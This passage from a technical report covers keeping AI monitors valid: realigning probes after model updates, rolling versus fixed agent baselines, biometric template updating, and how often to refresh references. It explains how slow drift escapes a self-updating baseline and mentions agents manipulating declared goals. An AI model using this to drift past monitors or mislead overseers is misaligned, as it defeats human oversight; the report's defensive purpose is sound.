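When the ranking has deteriorated, engineers can try to translate the new model's activations into the old model's. They run the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fit a function that maps each new list of activations to the matching old one. They then apply the old probe to the translated activations.

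Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update and layer. In 105 of them, the probe was not stale enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111. For the personal-information monitor, which was the most fragile, it restored AUROC to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to deliberately mismatched prompts made the probes much worse, which suggests that the successful maps captured a real correspondence between the models.

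Shire and Kim's results look much less encouraging. They tried two kinds of map on nine updates from each of three groups. The false-alarm rate was wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with a ridge regression, and in 13 of 27 with a map that only rotates or reflects the activations.

The studies disagree because they measure different things. Duan counts a probe as repaired if realignment recovers at least half of the lost AUROC or brings it above 0.70. For example, a probe whose AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.81 and then recovers to 0.88 counts as repaired. Shire and Kim also found that AUROC was good after realignment in every case, but it had been good before, so realignment had no ranking to restore. They then checked whether the old threshold still flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts, which Duan's definition does not consider.

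A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true of one probe. Suppose realignment moves every score a fifth of the way towards the harmless average. The order of the scores doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.917. But the harmless scores are now less spread out, so the old threshold flags 0.2 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent. The harmful scores have also moved down, so the catch rate falls from 36 to 17 per cent.

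A ridge regression can compress scores like this because it is designed to shrink its estimates. But only one of Shire and Kim's three recorded predictions about the maps' behavior held up, so the exact cause of the errors is unsettled. Whatever the cause, engineers should reset the threshold after realigning, using harmless prompts that they did not use to fit the map.

### Describing each request by its distance from examples

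Engineers can also prepare a probe for updates before they happen. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) proposes describing each request by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Unlike the anchor set for checking a judge, these anchors have no human scores. If an update rotates all the activations together, the angle between a request and each anchor stays the same, just as turning a map doesn't change the angle between two roads.

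Bakker and Louizos (2026) applied this to probes in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They joined the activations from several layers into one list and measured the angle between that list and the corresponding list for each example. The probe takes only those angles as input. After Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned, ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 8.1 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale, while the example-based probes lost 0.1 to 1.2. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary probes lost 8.0 to 9.8 points and example-based probes lost 3.3 to 4.2.

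The rotation argument doesn't fully explain this success. If it did, rerunning the examples through the updated model should have helped, since the requests and examples would then have moved together, but the results were mixed. On Qwen2.5-3B with the larger amount of fine-tuning, rerunning the examples increased the losses from about 3.5 points to about 6. Example-based probes that used only one layer did worse than ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-7B in every fine-tuning test. Combining several layers may therefore account for much of the benefit.

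The method's clearest advantage is that it can transfer a probe to a model with a different number of layers or activations, where an ordinary probe can't be used at all. Bakker and Louizos moved safety probes between models of several families, and the probes kept an average of 85 per cent of their AUROC advantage over guessing, but some transfers failed. A probe that predicted whether a model's mathematical answer would be correct scored 52 on GPT-OSS-20B, where guessing scores 50 and a probe trained on that model scored 79. Doubling the number of examples didn't reliably improve the results.

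The update tests measure AUROC, so they don't show whether an old threshold would still be correct. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes between models, the share of positive cases caught at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate fell further than AUROC did. An operator who uses this method still has to recheck the threshold.

### Retraining, and choosing between the repairs

Retraining fits a new probe to the updated model's activations. In 42 conditions that Duan tested, a retrained probe recovered a median of 98 per cent of the AUROC that the old one had lost. The information was usually still in the model's activations, but along a different direction from the one the old probe used.

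How much new labeling an update requires depends on what the monitor detects. If it looks for harmful requests, the bank can reuse its old labels, because updating the model doesn't change what customers asked. If it looks for something the model does, such as giving dangerous advice, people have to label the new model's answers. Computing can also be expensive. Kramár and colleagues found that training probes directly on long texts cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

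| Repair | What the bank needs | What it can restore | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Stored harmless prompts | The false-alarm rate | Check how many harmful requests the monitor catches |
| Realign activations | Unlabelled prompts and access to both models' activations | The ranking | Reset the threshold |
| Use distances from examples | A probe built this way before the update | Nothing, but it can reduce the loss of ranking | Check the threshold |
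| Retrain the probe | Labelled examples | The ranking | Set a new threshold |

The bank should measure the false-alarm rate, the catch rate and AUROC before choosing. If AUROC is unchanged and only the alarm rate has moved, a reset is enough. If AUROC has fallen and the bank has good labels that still apply, retraining is simpler than realignment and doesn't require the old model. Realignment is more useful when labels are scarce or the bank isn't allowed to keep them.

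### How far do these results apply?

Duan and Bakker and Louizos tested updates to models with two to seven billion parameters, and Shire and Kim tested models with up to nine billion. Tsatsos tested models of up to 32 billion, but mainly measured AUROC. The leading commercial models are much larger, and outsiders can't repeat the tests on them because they can't read the models' activations.

Most of the probes were linear and read a single layer. Shire and Kim repeated nine cases with a small neural network as the probe. False alarms at least doubled in seven of those cases, compared with eight when the probe was linear. The problem is therefore not limited to linear probes.

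Kramár and colleagues describe more elaborate systems, including some probes that use the strongest signal anywhere in a long text. They also tested a combination in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent of the total. If an update shifted the probe's scores, some harmful requests could move from the uncertain group into the group that the probe clears by itself, and the language model would not check them. None of the update studies tested such a combination.

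It is also unclear how often an update damages the ranking. Duan found big drops in about half of the fine-tuning conditions, and Shire and Kim found none in their main cases. This may be partly because Shire and Kim chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan counted six fixed layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.11. They also used different models, data and fine-tuning from Duan, and they regard the difference in results as unexplained.

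A bank that goes back to renting its model will have to rely on the provider for these checks. It can ask for two figures from before and after each update, both measured at the threshold in use: the share of a fixed set of harmless prompts that the monitor flags, and the share of a fixed set of harmful prompts that it catches.

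## Can a baseline that updates itself hide harmful change?

A baseline that updates itself can hide harmful change if the change is slow enough. Many systems that monitor AI agents recalculate "normal" from recent behaviour, so that ordinary changes don't keep setting off alarms. If an agent gets slightly worse every day, each day looks much like the ones just before it, and the baseline gets worse too. With a baseline that never changes, the decline will show up, but alarms will also keep going off after a legitimate change. Overseers can get much of the benefit of both by keeping the original baseline, comparing behaviour with old and new baselines, and having somebody approve each replacement.

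A biometric system benefits from updating its template as a person's face ages. But an overseer keeps a baseline to notice change, so a baseline that absorbs change can defeat its own purpose.

### What goes into a baseline

An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a database or a payment system, to carry out tasks. Suppose the bank lets its assistant look up accounts, refund fees and pass customers to staff. In January's logs, it refunded a fee in 2.0 per cent of conversations. The baseline might also include the average cost of a conversation, the share of requests the assistant refuses, and how often it uses each tool.

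The order of actions also matters. An assistant that used to check the fee rules before issuing each refund might start checking them afterwards. It would use both tools as often as before, so only a record of their order would reveal the change.

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, propose a separate baseline for each goal an agent pursues, since an assistant closing an account behaves differently from one explaining a fee. They compare the frequency and order of actions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with nothing in common:

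divergence = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of action *i* in the baseline, *qᵢ* is its share now, and *mᵢ* is the average of the two. If an agent's actions go from 75 per cent safe, 20 per cent borderline and 5 per cent risky to 15 per cent safe, 75 per cent borderline and 10 per cent risky, the divergence is 0.29.

An agent's behaviour differs a little between any two weeks, so the overseer also needs to know how much an unchanged agent varies. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes running an agent repeatedly on the same task with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. This measures the agent's own randomness. Live behaviour varies more because customers differ from day to day, so the bank should also measure the agent's behaviour over a few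 ordinary weeks.

The alarm threshold has to be based on the same comparison the monitor will make. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a monitor for agents at financial institutions, in which software turns the agent's written reasoning in each run into a list of numbers. For the riskiest agents, the baseline is the average of at least 500 approved runs, and the software compares it with the average of the latest 100 runs. To see how far apart the two averages can be by chance, the software repeatedly draws a sample of 500 runs and a sample of 100 from the approved set and measures the distance between their averages. It sets the alarm at the distance that only 5 per cent of these pairs exceed.

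Comparing two halves of the 500 approved runs underestimates the noise in the real comparison, because an average of 100 runs is noisier than an average of 250. The noise is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in the real comparison, but only to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 between the halves. In a simulation by Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, this shortcut raised an alarm about 90 per cent of the time for unchanged high-risk agents.

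### The blind spot of a rolling average

A *fixed* baseline stays as it was on the day somebody approved it. A *scheduled* baseline changes at set times, for example every Monday, when the previous week's average replaces it. A *rolling* baseline moves a little after every reading:

new baseline = old baseline + *α* × (today's reading − old baseline)

With a weight *α* of 0.05, the baseline moves a twentieth of the way towards each new reading.

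Suppose the assistant's behaviour drifts by *d* every day, and call the distance between today's reading and the baseline the gap, *g*. The update closes a share *α* of the gap, and the next day's drift adds *d*:

tomorrow's gap = (1 − *α*)*g* + *d*

The gap stops growing when the update removes as much as the drift adds (*αg* = *d*), so it settles at *d*/*α* however long the drift continues.

Suppose the bank's refund rate normally varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, then starts to rise by 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.02 points, a day. With *α* = 0.05, the gap between the rate and the baseline settles at 0.1/0.05 = 2 standard deviations, so an alarm set at 3 never sounds.

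| Day | Refund rate | Rolling baseline | Gap from rolling baseline | Gap from January's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.20% | 2.04% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 30 | 2.60% | 2.29% | 1.6 | 3 |
| 50 | 3.00% | 2.63% | 1.8 | 5 |
| 100 | 4.00% | 3.60% | 2.0 | 10 |

The gaps are in standard deviations. After 100 days the assistant is refunding twice as many fees, and 3.6 per cent counts as normal under the rolling baseline. Comparison with January's baseline would have triggered an alarm on day 31.

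These figures leave out day-to-day noise, which would push some readings over the alarm threshold. Once the gap has settled at 2, about one day in six would set off the alarm, compared with about one in 650 for an unchanged assistant. Somebody might well investigate, but many teams average several days' readings or ignore isolated alarms, and the alarms would not become more frequent as the refund rate kept climbing. If the drift were half as fast, only about one day in 40 would set off the alarm.

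If we ignore noise, an alarm set at *h* standard deviations misses any steady drift slower than *αh* standard deviations a day, which is 0.15 here. A smaller *α* lets the alarm catch slower drift, but the baseline takes longer to adjust to a legitimate change. Suppose the bank adopts a more generous refund policy, and the rate jumps by 5 standard deviations overnight. The table compares four baselines, with the alarm still set at 3.

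| Baseline | Harmful drift of 0.1 a day | Approved jump of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Alarm on day 31 | Alarms until somebody replaces the baseline |
| Rolling, *α* = 0.01 | Alarm on day 36 | 51 days of alarms |
| Rolling, *α* = 0.05 | No alarm | 10 days of alarms |
| Replaced every Monday | No alarm | 3 to 9 days of alarms, depending on the day of the jump |

The weekly baseline misses the drift because the assistant never gets more than 1 standard deviation away from the previous week's average.

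### What tests of agent monitors have found

Researchers have demonstrated the blind spot for agents only in simulation. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) simulated an agent that moved from mostly safe actions to mostly borderline ones, in the proportions given above. No single action broke a rule, so software that checked each action against the rules never reacted. A monitor that compared the agent with its own recent history gave a drift score that peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 over the last 38 steps, although the agent was still drifting. The score from a frozen baseline kept rising.

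Fernandez attributes the fall to the history filling up with drifted behaviour. That is plausible, but the result comes from one run with one random seed. The derivation above suggests that a rolling score should level off during steady drift, so some of the fall may be chance. At the end of the run, the rolling score was still higher than the frozen one in two of three scenarios, though the scores use different formulas and their sizes can't be compared directly. Fernandez repeated the frozen-baseline test in a real agent framework, but a simple program chose the tools instead of a language model.

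Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, reports much better results for a rolling baseline. The monitor tracks five scores, covering capability, robustness, safety, human trust and cost, with a weight of 0.25. In simulations, it detected an agent straying from its goal after 5.6 seconds, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed limits, and false alarms fell from 4.5 to 0.9 per cent. Shukla also collected two weeks of real logs containing 8,400 events, but these figures come from the simulations.

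For drift that develops over months, Shukla's design has a larger blind spot than the simple rolling average. The software first subtracts a rolling average of the last 80 readings from each measurement, so steady drift soon produces a constant score. The second rolling average then catches up with that constant, and the gap between them shrinks to zero. The alarm on each score can therefore sound only near the start of the drift. A separate test covers all five scores together, but its averages also update continually.

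Some monitors compare two rolling averages of different lengths. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that has run for over six months at a large US retailer. Every four hours, an AI judge scores a sample of the retailer's product recommendations. The software compares each run with the average of the past seven days to catch sudden faults. It also compares the seven-day average with a 30-day average to catch slow ones, and warns if the seven-day share of poor recommendations is at least ten percentage points higher.

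Comparing the seven-day average with the 30-day average catches more than a single rolling average would, but it still misses drift that is slow enough. The middle of the 30-day period is 15 days ago and that of the seven-day period is 3.5 days ago, so under steady drift the averages differ by 11.5 days' worth of change. If the share of poor recommendations rises by 0.8 points a day, the averages stay about 9 points apart and trigger no warning, even though the share rises by 40 points in 50 days.

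Nesen and colleagues chose the limits by judgement and have not yet measured how quickly the drift checks react or how often they raise false alarms. They intend the checks to complement regular re-scoring of a fixed set of examples. Like the anchor set described earlier, that set can show that the judge has changed but not that the recommendations have slowly got worse.

MI9 replaces an agent's baseline only when the agent declares a new goal and behaves consistently with it. It also checks for agents that manipulate their declared goals. Wang and colleagues tested the whole system on 1,033 scenarios generated by a language model, and it detected 99.81 per cent of violations. That result combines several kinds of check, so it is little evidence about whether the baseline rule works.

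### What a fixed baseline costs

The most informative comparison of fixed and updating baselines comes from industrial equipment. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same five detection programs on recordings from two water testbeds and an industrial control testbed. Some of the readings in these recordings came from simulated attacks.

On the water treatment recording, the fixed baseline was nearly useless as an alarm for four of the five programs. Its threshold would have flagged 1 per cent of normal readings in the training data, but it flagged about 80 per cent of later normal readings, after the equipment's normal behaviour had changed.

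Updating the baseline every hour from a 12-hour window created the opposite problem, because the recording includes a ten-hour attack, long enough to make up most of the baseline. For the one program whose fixed baseline still worked, updating lowered AUROC from 0.887 to 0.518, barely better than guessing.

Shi and colleagues also tried pausing the updates whenever an unusual number of alarms sounded. This raised one program's AUROC from 0.709 with constant updating to 0.920, but it didn't help the program whose AUROC had fallen to 0.518.

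Shi and colleagues got the best results by updating a baseline only when typical readings had moved far from it. Across all 15 combinations of program and recording, the average AUROC was 0.809 with this rule, compared with 0.751 for never updating and 0.759 for always updating with pauses. In all eight cases where this rule meant keeping the old baseline, updating it instead made detection worse.

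But the rule used the whole recording, which a live operator wouldn't have, and a long attack can also shift typical readings. In another test, on a batch chemical plant, only five of the 17 updates the rule recommended improved detection. The evidence therefore supports updating selectively more strongly than it supports relying on any particular rule to choose the updates.

Fixed references for AI agents have similar drawbacks. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly sent agents' tools the same requests for up to 77 days and compared the answers with those recorded at approval. From day 22 onwards, the same seven tools gave answers that differed from the recorded ones, although every server still reported its original version number. A bank that relied on version numbers to detect changes would have missed all seven.

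Some differences were not faults. A tool that reports current conditions had the maximum drift score throughout, presumably because conditions always differ from those on the day of approval. Another tool seemed to change on day 69 because something had changed on the researchers' computer.

A constant alarm can hide harm as effectively as a silent one. After the bank's approved jump of 5 standard deviations, January's baseline sets off the alarm nearly every day. If the assistant then starts refunding fees to people who aren't entitled to refunds, the alarm goes off just as it did the day before, and by then staff have probably muted it.

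### How a stranger's face gets into a template

Biometric researchers have studied automatic updating for years. In the traditional version, which *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?* (2020) calls "self-update", a face recognition system compares a new photograph with those it has stored for the person and adds it if it is close enough.

It is hard to decide what counts as close enough, and *Seamless Multimodal Biometrics for Continuous Personalised Wellbeing Monitoring* (2023) notes that no rule is widely accepted. Systems generally use a sample if its score is above a threshold, which some researchers set at the point where their tests accepted no strangers.

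Suppose the office gate mistakes Tom for Maria one dark morning and stores his photograph under her name. If the gate never updated its records, the mistake would have let him in once. Because it does update them, his later photographs match the stored one, and he can enter as Maria every day until somebody inspects her record.

A strict threshold makes this less likely but can't rule it out. If a test of 10,000 comparisons between strangers produces no false matches, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000. A strict threshold also rejects the photographs that look least like the old template, which the system needs to keep up with an ageing face.

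*Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems* (2012) explains that a *co-update* system avoids this problem by using two traits. If Maria's finger matches clearly, the system can store her new face photograph even though it matches the old one poorly. The finger match can still be wrong, however. According to *Performance Evaluation of Biometric Template Update* (2012), only supervised updating guarantees that no impostor's data enters the template.

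Tabassi and colleagues give similar advice for NIST. They recommend against automatic updating unless the operator has thoroughly considered the security context. By default, people should re-enrol only in front of a trained operator, who checks for contact lenses, artificial fingerprints and face masks. They also advise agencies that search for visa or benefits fraud to keep every old sample and search all of them, because the newest one may be a bad picture.

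An AI baseline that learns only from normal-looking readings has the same weakness as self-update. In the refund example, the gap never goes above 2 standard deviations, so a rule that accepts readings within 3 would accept all of them, and the baseline would absorb the change the bank needed to find. The same rule would reject every reading after the approved jump of 5, so the baseline would never catch up. Anyone who wanted a baseline to accept bad behaviour could introduce that behaviour slowly.

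### Comparing with both the old and the new

The bank can avoid choosing between a fixed and a rolling baseline by using both. The combination of alarms gives staff a first idea of what happened:

| Differs from the original? | Differs from recent behaviour? | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing the baselines can detect |
| Yes | Yes | A sudden change |
| Yes | No | A slow change, or a sudden one some time ago |
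| No | Yes | A return to the original behaviour |

The last row would apply if a provider withdrew a faulty update after a few weeks. A slow harmful drift appears in the third row, but so does every approved change that has since become routine. To tell them apart, the bank needs another baseline that records the most recently approved behaviour. Staff can then ignore the difference from January's 2 per cent refund rate as long as the rate stays near the approved 3 per cent. If it gradually rises to 4 per cent, comparison with the approved baseline will trigger an alarm.

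Having a person approve each new baseline doesn't remove the blind spot by itself. Suppose the baseline moves 2 standard deviations in the same direction at every monthly review, and the reviewer sees only a comparison with the previous month. After ten approvals that each looked reasonable, the baseline would have moved 20 standard deviations. Every request for approval should therefore show how far the proposed baseline is from the original as well as from the latest approved one.

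*Nautilus Compass* (2026) builds this kind of comparison into its software. Users mark the monitor's alerts as right or wrong, and the software proposes new reference examples based on their answers. Before adopting them, it runs the same evaluation with the original examples and with the new ones. This can catch an adapted set that performs worse, but only on the kinds of behaviour the evaluation covers.

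Changes in what customers ask for make the original baseline harder to use. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent and regularly giving it a sample of the current agent's live requests, so that a new kind of customer affects both versions equally. The bank could do this with an open model on its own computers, as long as the copy only simulates refunds, but not with a rented model that the provider has withdrawn. Richard and colleagues took the idea from a review of testing methods and did not try it out.

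### Who approves a new baseline, and what should they record?

A useful record shows what the approval covered, as in this example: "On 3 April we made the refund policy more generous. Refunds rose from 2 to 3 per cent within two days. Staff read 100 of the new refunds and found 98 within the policy." If refunds later reach 4 per cent, a reader can see that nobody approved the further rise. An entry such as "baseline updated, too many alarms" gives a later investigator nothing to check.

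As with test results, the bank should keep the data behind each baseline, not just the averages. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend a log that staff can add to but not secretly alter, and that risk managers can read without going through the business unit that runs the agent. They also want people to read at least a tenth of the runs in a new baseline and confirm that the reasoning is acceptable.

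When the underlying model changes, Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend the agent, discard its baseline and build a new one from freshly approved runs. It makes sense to stop using the old baseline for alarms, since it describes a different model, but the bank should archive it because it will be needed to see how the new version differs. Suspending a customer service assistant would also be very disruptive if the provider changes the model every few weeks. The bank might instead let the assistant keep answering questions but stop it from issuing refunds until the review is finished.

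The people who change the assistant shouldn't approve its baseline. Engineers who have just released a new version may sincerely believe that the alarms reflect an improvement, and the alarms also interrupt their other work. Richard and colleagues note that an authority outside the organisation that tested a military system typically decides whether to put it into use. A small bank could ask its fraud team to approve the refund baseline.

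The case for separate approval rests on general experience of organisations, since none of these AI proposals measured whether it leads to better decisions. It will do little if the approver can't understand the evidence or has no power to refuse. The bank can test this by occasionally submitting a baseline built from runs with known faults and seeing whether the approver rejects it.

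## How often should a reference be refreshed?

Overseers should recheck their references whenever they hear that the AI model has been updated, and run cheap checks in between to catch unannounced updates. A fixed replacement schedule works for passport photographs because adults' faces change slowly, but an AI model may stay the same for months and then change overnight. Most checks will give no reason to replace a reference. How often to run the cheap checks depends on what they cost, how often the model changes and how much harm an outdated reference does.

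### Where five, ten and twelve years come from

Governments most often issue passports for five or ten years. Tabassi and colleagues note that the expiry date forces people to have a new photograph taken, but the choice of date also depends a good deal on convenience. According to the record of the Oireachtas (2015), Ireland's parliament, the Irish government reasoned that children need passports that expire sooner because their appearance changes a great deal within a few years, while adults generally don't. It also reasoned that offering adults such passports would increase demand and require passport offices to hire more staff.

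Singapore changed how long its passports last more because of their chips than because of holders' faces. It cut the term to five years in 2005, when its passports became biometric, so that it could monitor the technology's stability and make improvements at each renewal. Biometric Update reported that Singapore raised the adult term to ten years in 2021 because it had more confidence in the chips and wanted to spare people renewals. Passports for under-16s still last five years.

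US federal employees carry identity cards that hold their fingerprints and a face image. NIST's *Common Identification, Security, and Privacy Requirements* lets agencies rely on the biometric records behind a card for at most 12 years, and lets them take new ones sooner to counter ageing. In 2013 NIST raised the maximum life of a card from five years to six, so 12 years is two card lives. This suggests, but does not establish, that the limit was chosen for administrative convenience. The police records described earlier suggest that the limit suits fingerprints better than face images.

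The federal rules also require an agency to compare the employee with the stored biometrics when it replaces a card. If they don't match, an operator has to inspect two identity documents and compare the person with the stored photograph. The agency therefore discovers a stale template at the next replacement, even if the 12-year limit hasn't been reached.

India's national identity system, Aadhaar, ties re-enrolment to children's growth. *The Aadhaar (Enrolment and Update) Regulations, 2016* (2016), from UIDAI, the authority that runs the system, require new biometrics when a child turns five and again at 15. Younger children give only a photograph because their fingerprints and irises are not yet mature, according to UIDAI (2025). The system first records both at the age-five update, which staff handle much like a new enrolment, including a search for duplicates (UIDAI, *When Mandatory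 Biometric Update is to be conducted?*).

These ages have a basis in biology, but the regulations don't base them on measured error rates, and a record made at age five has to last through most of a child's growth. Under the regulations, adults may renew their proof of identity and address every ten years, but this doesn't update their biometrics. UIDAI has separately asked adults to update their biometrics voluntarily every ten years. It may also notify people whose stored biometrics fall below a set threshold, according to Business Standard's *How to change biometric information in Aadhaar card*.

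Even a compulsory schedule needs enforcement. UIDAI can deactivate a child's Aadhaar number if it still has not been updated after the child turns seven, but it had to take the service into schools. IANS's *UIDAI completes over 2 crore biometric updates for schoolchildren under Aadhaar drive* (2026) reports more than 20 million updates in a campaign that began in September 2025 and reached over 156,000 schools.

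### Setting the date from measured decay

Pete Langenfeld, a manager at the Michigan State Police, based his advice more directly on evidence. In MSUToday's *Aging faces could increase security risks* (2017), he recommended taking new photographs every four to five years, after Best-Rowden and Jain found that software could still recognise 99 per cent of faces from photographs up to six years old. His advice was for organisations that can require a new photograph, since the police mostly have to wait until they arrest the person again.

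The evidence behind the advice is out of date, because newer software kept the same Florida photographs usable for four more years. An agency that bases its refresh schedule on measured decay has to recalculate the schedule whenever it changes its software.

*Automated Facial Age Estimation* (Ngan and Grother, 2014) sketches how NIST might set reissue dates. Its chart, which uses dummy values, plots the average match score by age at enrolment, with a separate line for each length of time since the photograph and a horizontal line for the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60. If people enrolled at 15 average 62 after two years and 48 after five, they need a new photograph after about two years. If people enrolled at 35 still average 62 after ten years, they can keep theirs for ten years.

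An agency that used the method should plot its weakest 1 per cent of scores instead of the average. It also needs a separate chart for each use. Searching a large database requires higher scores than checking one person against one photograph, as Ngan and Grother point out, so a photograph that still works at a border gate may already be too old for a police search.

They add that ageing often doesn't matter in practice, because agencies reissue documents and companies improve their software faster than faces age. The exceptions are applicants who reuse an old photograph for a new document, and police and counter-terrorism work, where nobody can schedule the next photograph.

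Tabassi and colleagues advise agencies to plan and document re-enrolment, and to base it on measurements of how scores change over time. An agency that keeps biometrics on a central server should store a collection date and an expiry date with each record, and may want to keep expired records for investigations. The bank can label its AI references the same way, for example by marking a probe's threshold "set on 3 April for version 2.1, invalid after any change to the weights".

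### The calendar, a known event or measured decay

A fixed schedule is easy to plan and audit, and it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. It works well if a reference ages slowly and fairly predictably. It works badly for a rented model, because the provider might install a new version the day after the bank's annual review. Replacing an AI baseline on a schedule can also do harm. The baseline that was replaced every Monday, for example, absorbed each week's drift.

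To keep up with sudden changes, the bank should recheck its references when the provider announces an update, the judge changes, a fee rises or a new group of customers arrives. The list has to include changes that sound minor, since as few as 25 steps of fine-tuning upset one monitor's threshold. But event triggers only work for events that somebody reports, and providers don't announce every update.

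With measured decay, the overseer watches a score and acts when it crosses a limit. UIDAI does this when it notifies people whose stored biometrics are poor. This avoids replacing references that still work, but the warning comes after the damage has begun. The score may also change because the measuring instrument changed. If software refreshes the reference automatically whenever the score falls, it will miss the same problems as a self-updating baseline.

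Little research compares these approaches directly. Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti (2025), in *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates*, measured how compact face templates for smart cards change with age, and suggested re-enrolling people every five to ten years. They left a comparison between fixed schedules and refreshes triggered by instability to future work. Their interval is only a rough guide, because they didn't calculate it from a target error rate, and their introduction and results give different rates of ageing (1.06 and 1.36 bits a decade for the shorter template).

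The three triggers work best together for an AI system. A known event should prompt an immediate check, and quick scheduled checks should catch changes nobody reported. A bad result should prompt an investigation, and the reference should be replaced only if the findings justify it.

### How long to wait between checks

Suppose the bank checks a reference every *T* days, and each check costs *c*. Checking then costs *c*/*T* a day.

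Changes that make the reference stale arrive at random, at a rate of *λ* a day. On average a change falls halfway between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 days. If each of those days costs *L*, staleness costs *λLT*/2 a day on average. The total is:

daily cost = *c*/*T* + *λLT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to *T* to zero:

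−*c*/*T*² + *λL*/2 = 0

*T* = √(2*c*/(*λL*))

If a check costs $100, a change happens about once every 30 days (*λ* = 1/30), and each day a change goes undetected costs $60, then *λL* = 2 and *T* = √(200/2) = 10 days.

| Days between checks | Cost of checking, per day | Cost of staleness, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 | $2 | $52 |
| 5 | $20 | $5 | $25 |
| 10 | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| 20 | $5 | $20 | $25 |

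The cost of repairing the reference doesn't appear in the formula. The bank pays it about once per change, however often it checks.

Because of the square root, errors in the estimates change the result fairly little. If the true value of *L* is four times the bank's estimate, the best interval is half as long as the one it chose, and the mistake raises the total cost by only 25 per cent. An interval of one or two weeks would be reasonable here even though none of the three numbers is exact.

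The formula slightly overstates the cost of long intervals because it counts some stale days twice when the reference changes more than once between checks. Counting each stale day once gives an interval of 11 days instead of 10. Finding and fixing a stale reference gives the bank an average of 30 days with a correct one, worth $60 each, so a check that costs more than $1,800 can't pay for itself. The simple formula would still give an interval of 42 days for a check at that price.

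### Checks that miss changes or raise false alarms

The derivation assumes that a check always detects a change. If each check instead has an independent 50% chance of detecting it, the bank will miss a change once on average before finding it. The average delay triples, from half an interval to one and a half, so the best interval shrinks by a factor of √3, from 10 days to about 6. The bank may do better to pay for a larger sample than to check more often.

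False alarms are a reason to check less often. If 5 per cent of checks raise a false alarm, and each takes $2,000 of staff time to investigate, every check costs an extra $100 on average. That doubles *c* and lengthens the interval to 14 days.

Investigation costs matter most for fingerprints because the checks are cheap. Each B3IT check costs about a fortieth of a cent. With the 0.86 changes a year from Chauvin and colleagues' live survey and the same $60 a day, the formula gives an interval of about an hour and a half between checks. But if one check in 1,000 raises a false alarm that costs $100 to investigate, the interval grows to about 29 hours. Paying for a more reliable fingerprint would then help more than finding a cheaper one.

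### When the numbers are guesses

The daily cost of staleness is usually the hardest number to estimate. The bank can calculate the cost of a day of unjustified refunds, but not the cost of a broken monitor letting through one request that helps a fraudster empty an account. If the true daily cost is 100 times the estimate, the best interval in the example is one day, and checking every ten days costs about five times as much in total as checking daily.

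When a rare failure could be very serious, the bank should decide how long it can tolerate being unprotected. If it can't accept more than two days with a broken fraud monitor, it has to check the monitor at least every two days, even if the formula gives a longer interval.

The rate of change is uncertain too. The survey's 0.86 changes a year would lengthen the interval for a $100 check to 38 days, but the survey counted only large shifts in the models' outputs, not changes in the bank's fees, customers or judge, any of which can also make a reference stale. A bank that has found no changes in 12 months of reliable checks still can't rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a rate of about one change every four months.

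Updates also tend to come in clusters. A provider may release a new version, fix its faults over the following week and then leave it alone for months. If 12 changes a year arrive in four short bursts, most of them affect a reference that is already stale, so the effective rate is closer to four a year. That would lengthen the interval between checks from 10 days to 17. But checking every 17 days could catch the fixes that follow a release too late, so the bank should check daily for a week or two after any change it detects, then return to the longer interval.

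### The same calculation for gradual ageing

Gradual ageing has no moment at which a reference goes stale. Instead, the daily cost of errors climbs until somebody refreshes the record. If the cost climbs in a straight line, a similar formula gives the best time between refreshes:

*T* = √(2*R*/*k*)

Here *R* is the cost of a refresh and *k* is how much the yearly cost of errors grows each year.

In the office-gate example, wrongful rejections rose from 2 to 6 per cent in eight years, or half a percentage point a year. In an office with 200 staff who each enter once a day, that adds one wrongful rejection a day each year. If each rejection costs $2 in guard time and there are 250 working days a year, the annual cost rises by $500 every year. Re-enrolling everyone at $20 each costs $4,000, so the best interval is √(2 × 4,000/500) = 4 years.

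This helps to explain why passports last longer than the office's templates should. Renewing a passport costs the traveller and the passport office far more than $20, and most people go through a border gate much less often than an office door. It is therefore reasonable for the Irish government to consider staffing, as long as somebody has also measured how errors grow.

The straight line is a simplification. If scores start far above the threshold, errors hardly rise for years and then climb quickly. In that case, an agency should wait to refresh the reference until shortly before errors start to climb.

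### Letting past results set the next interval

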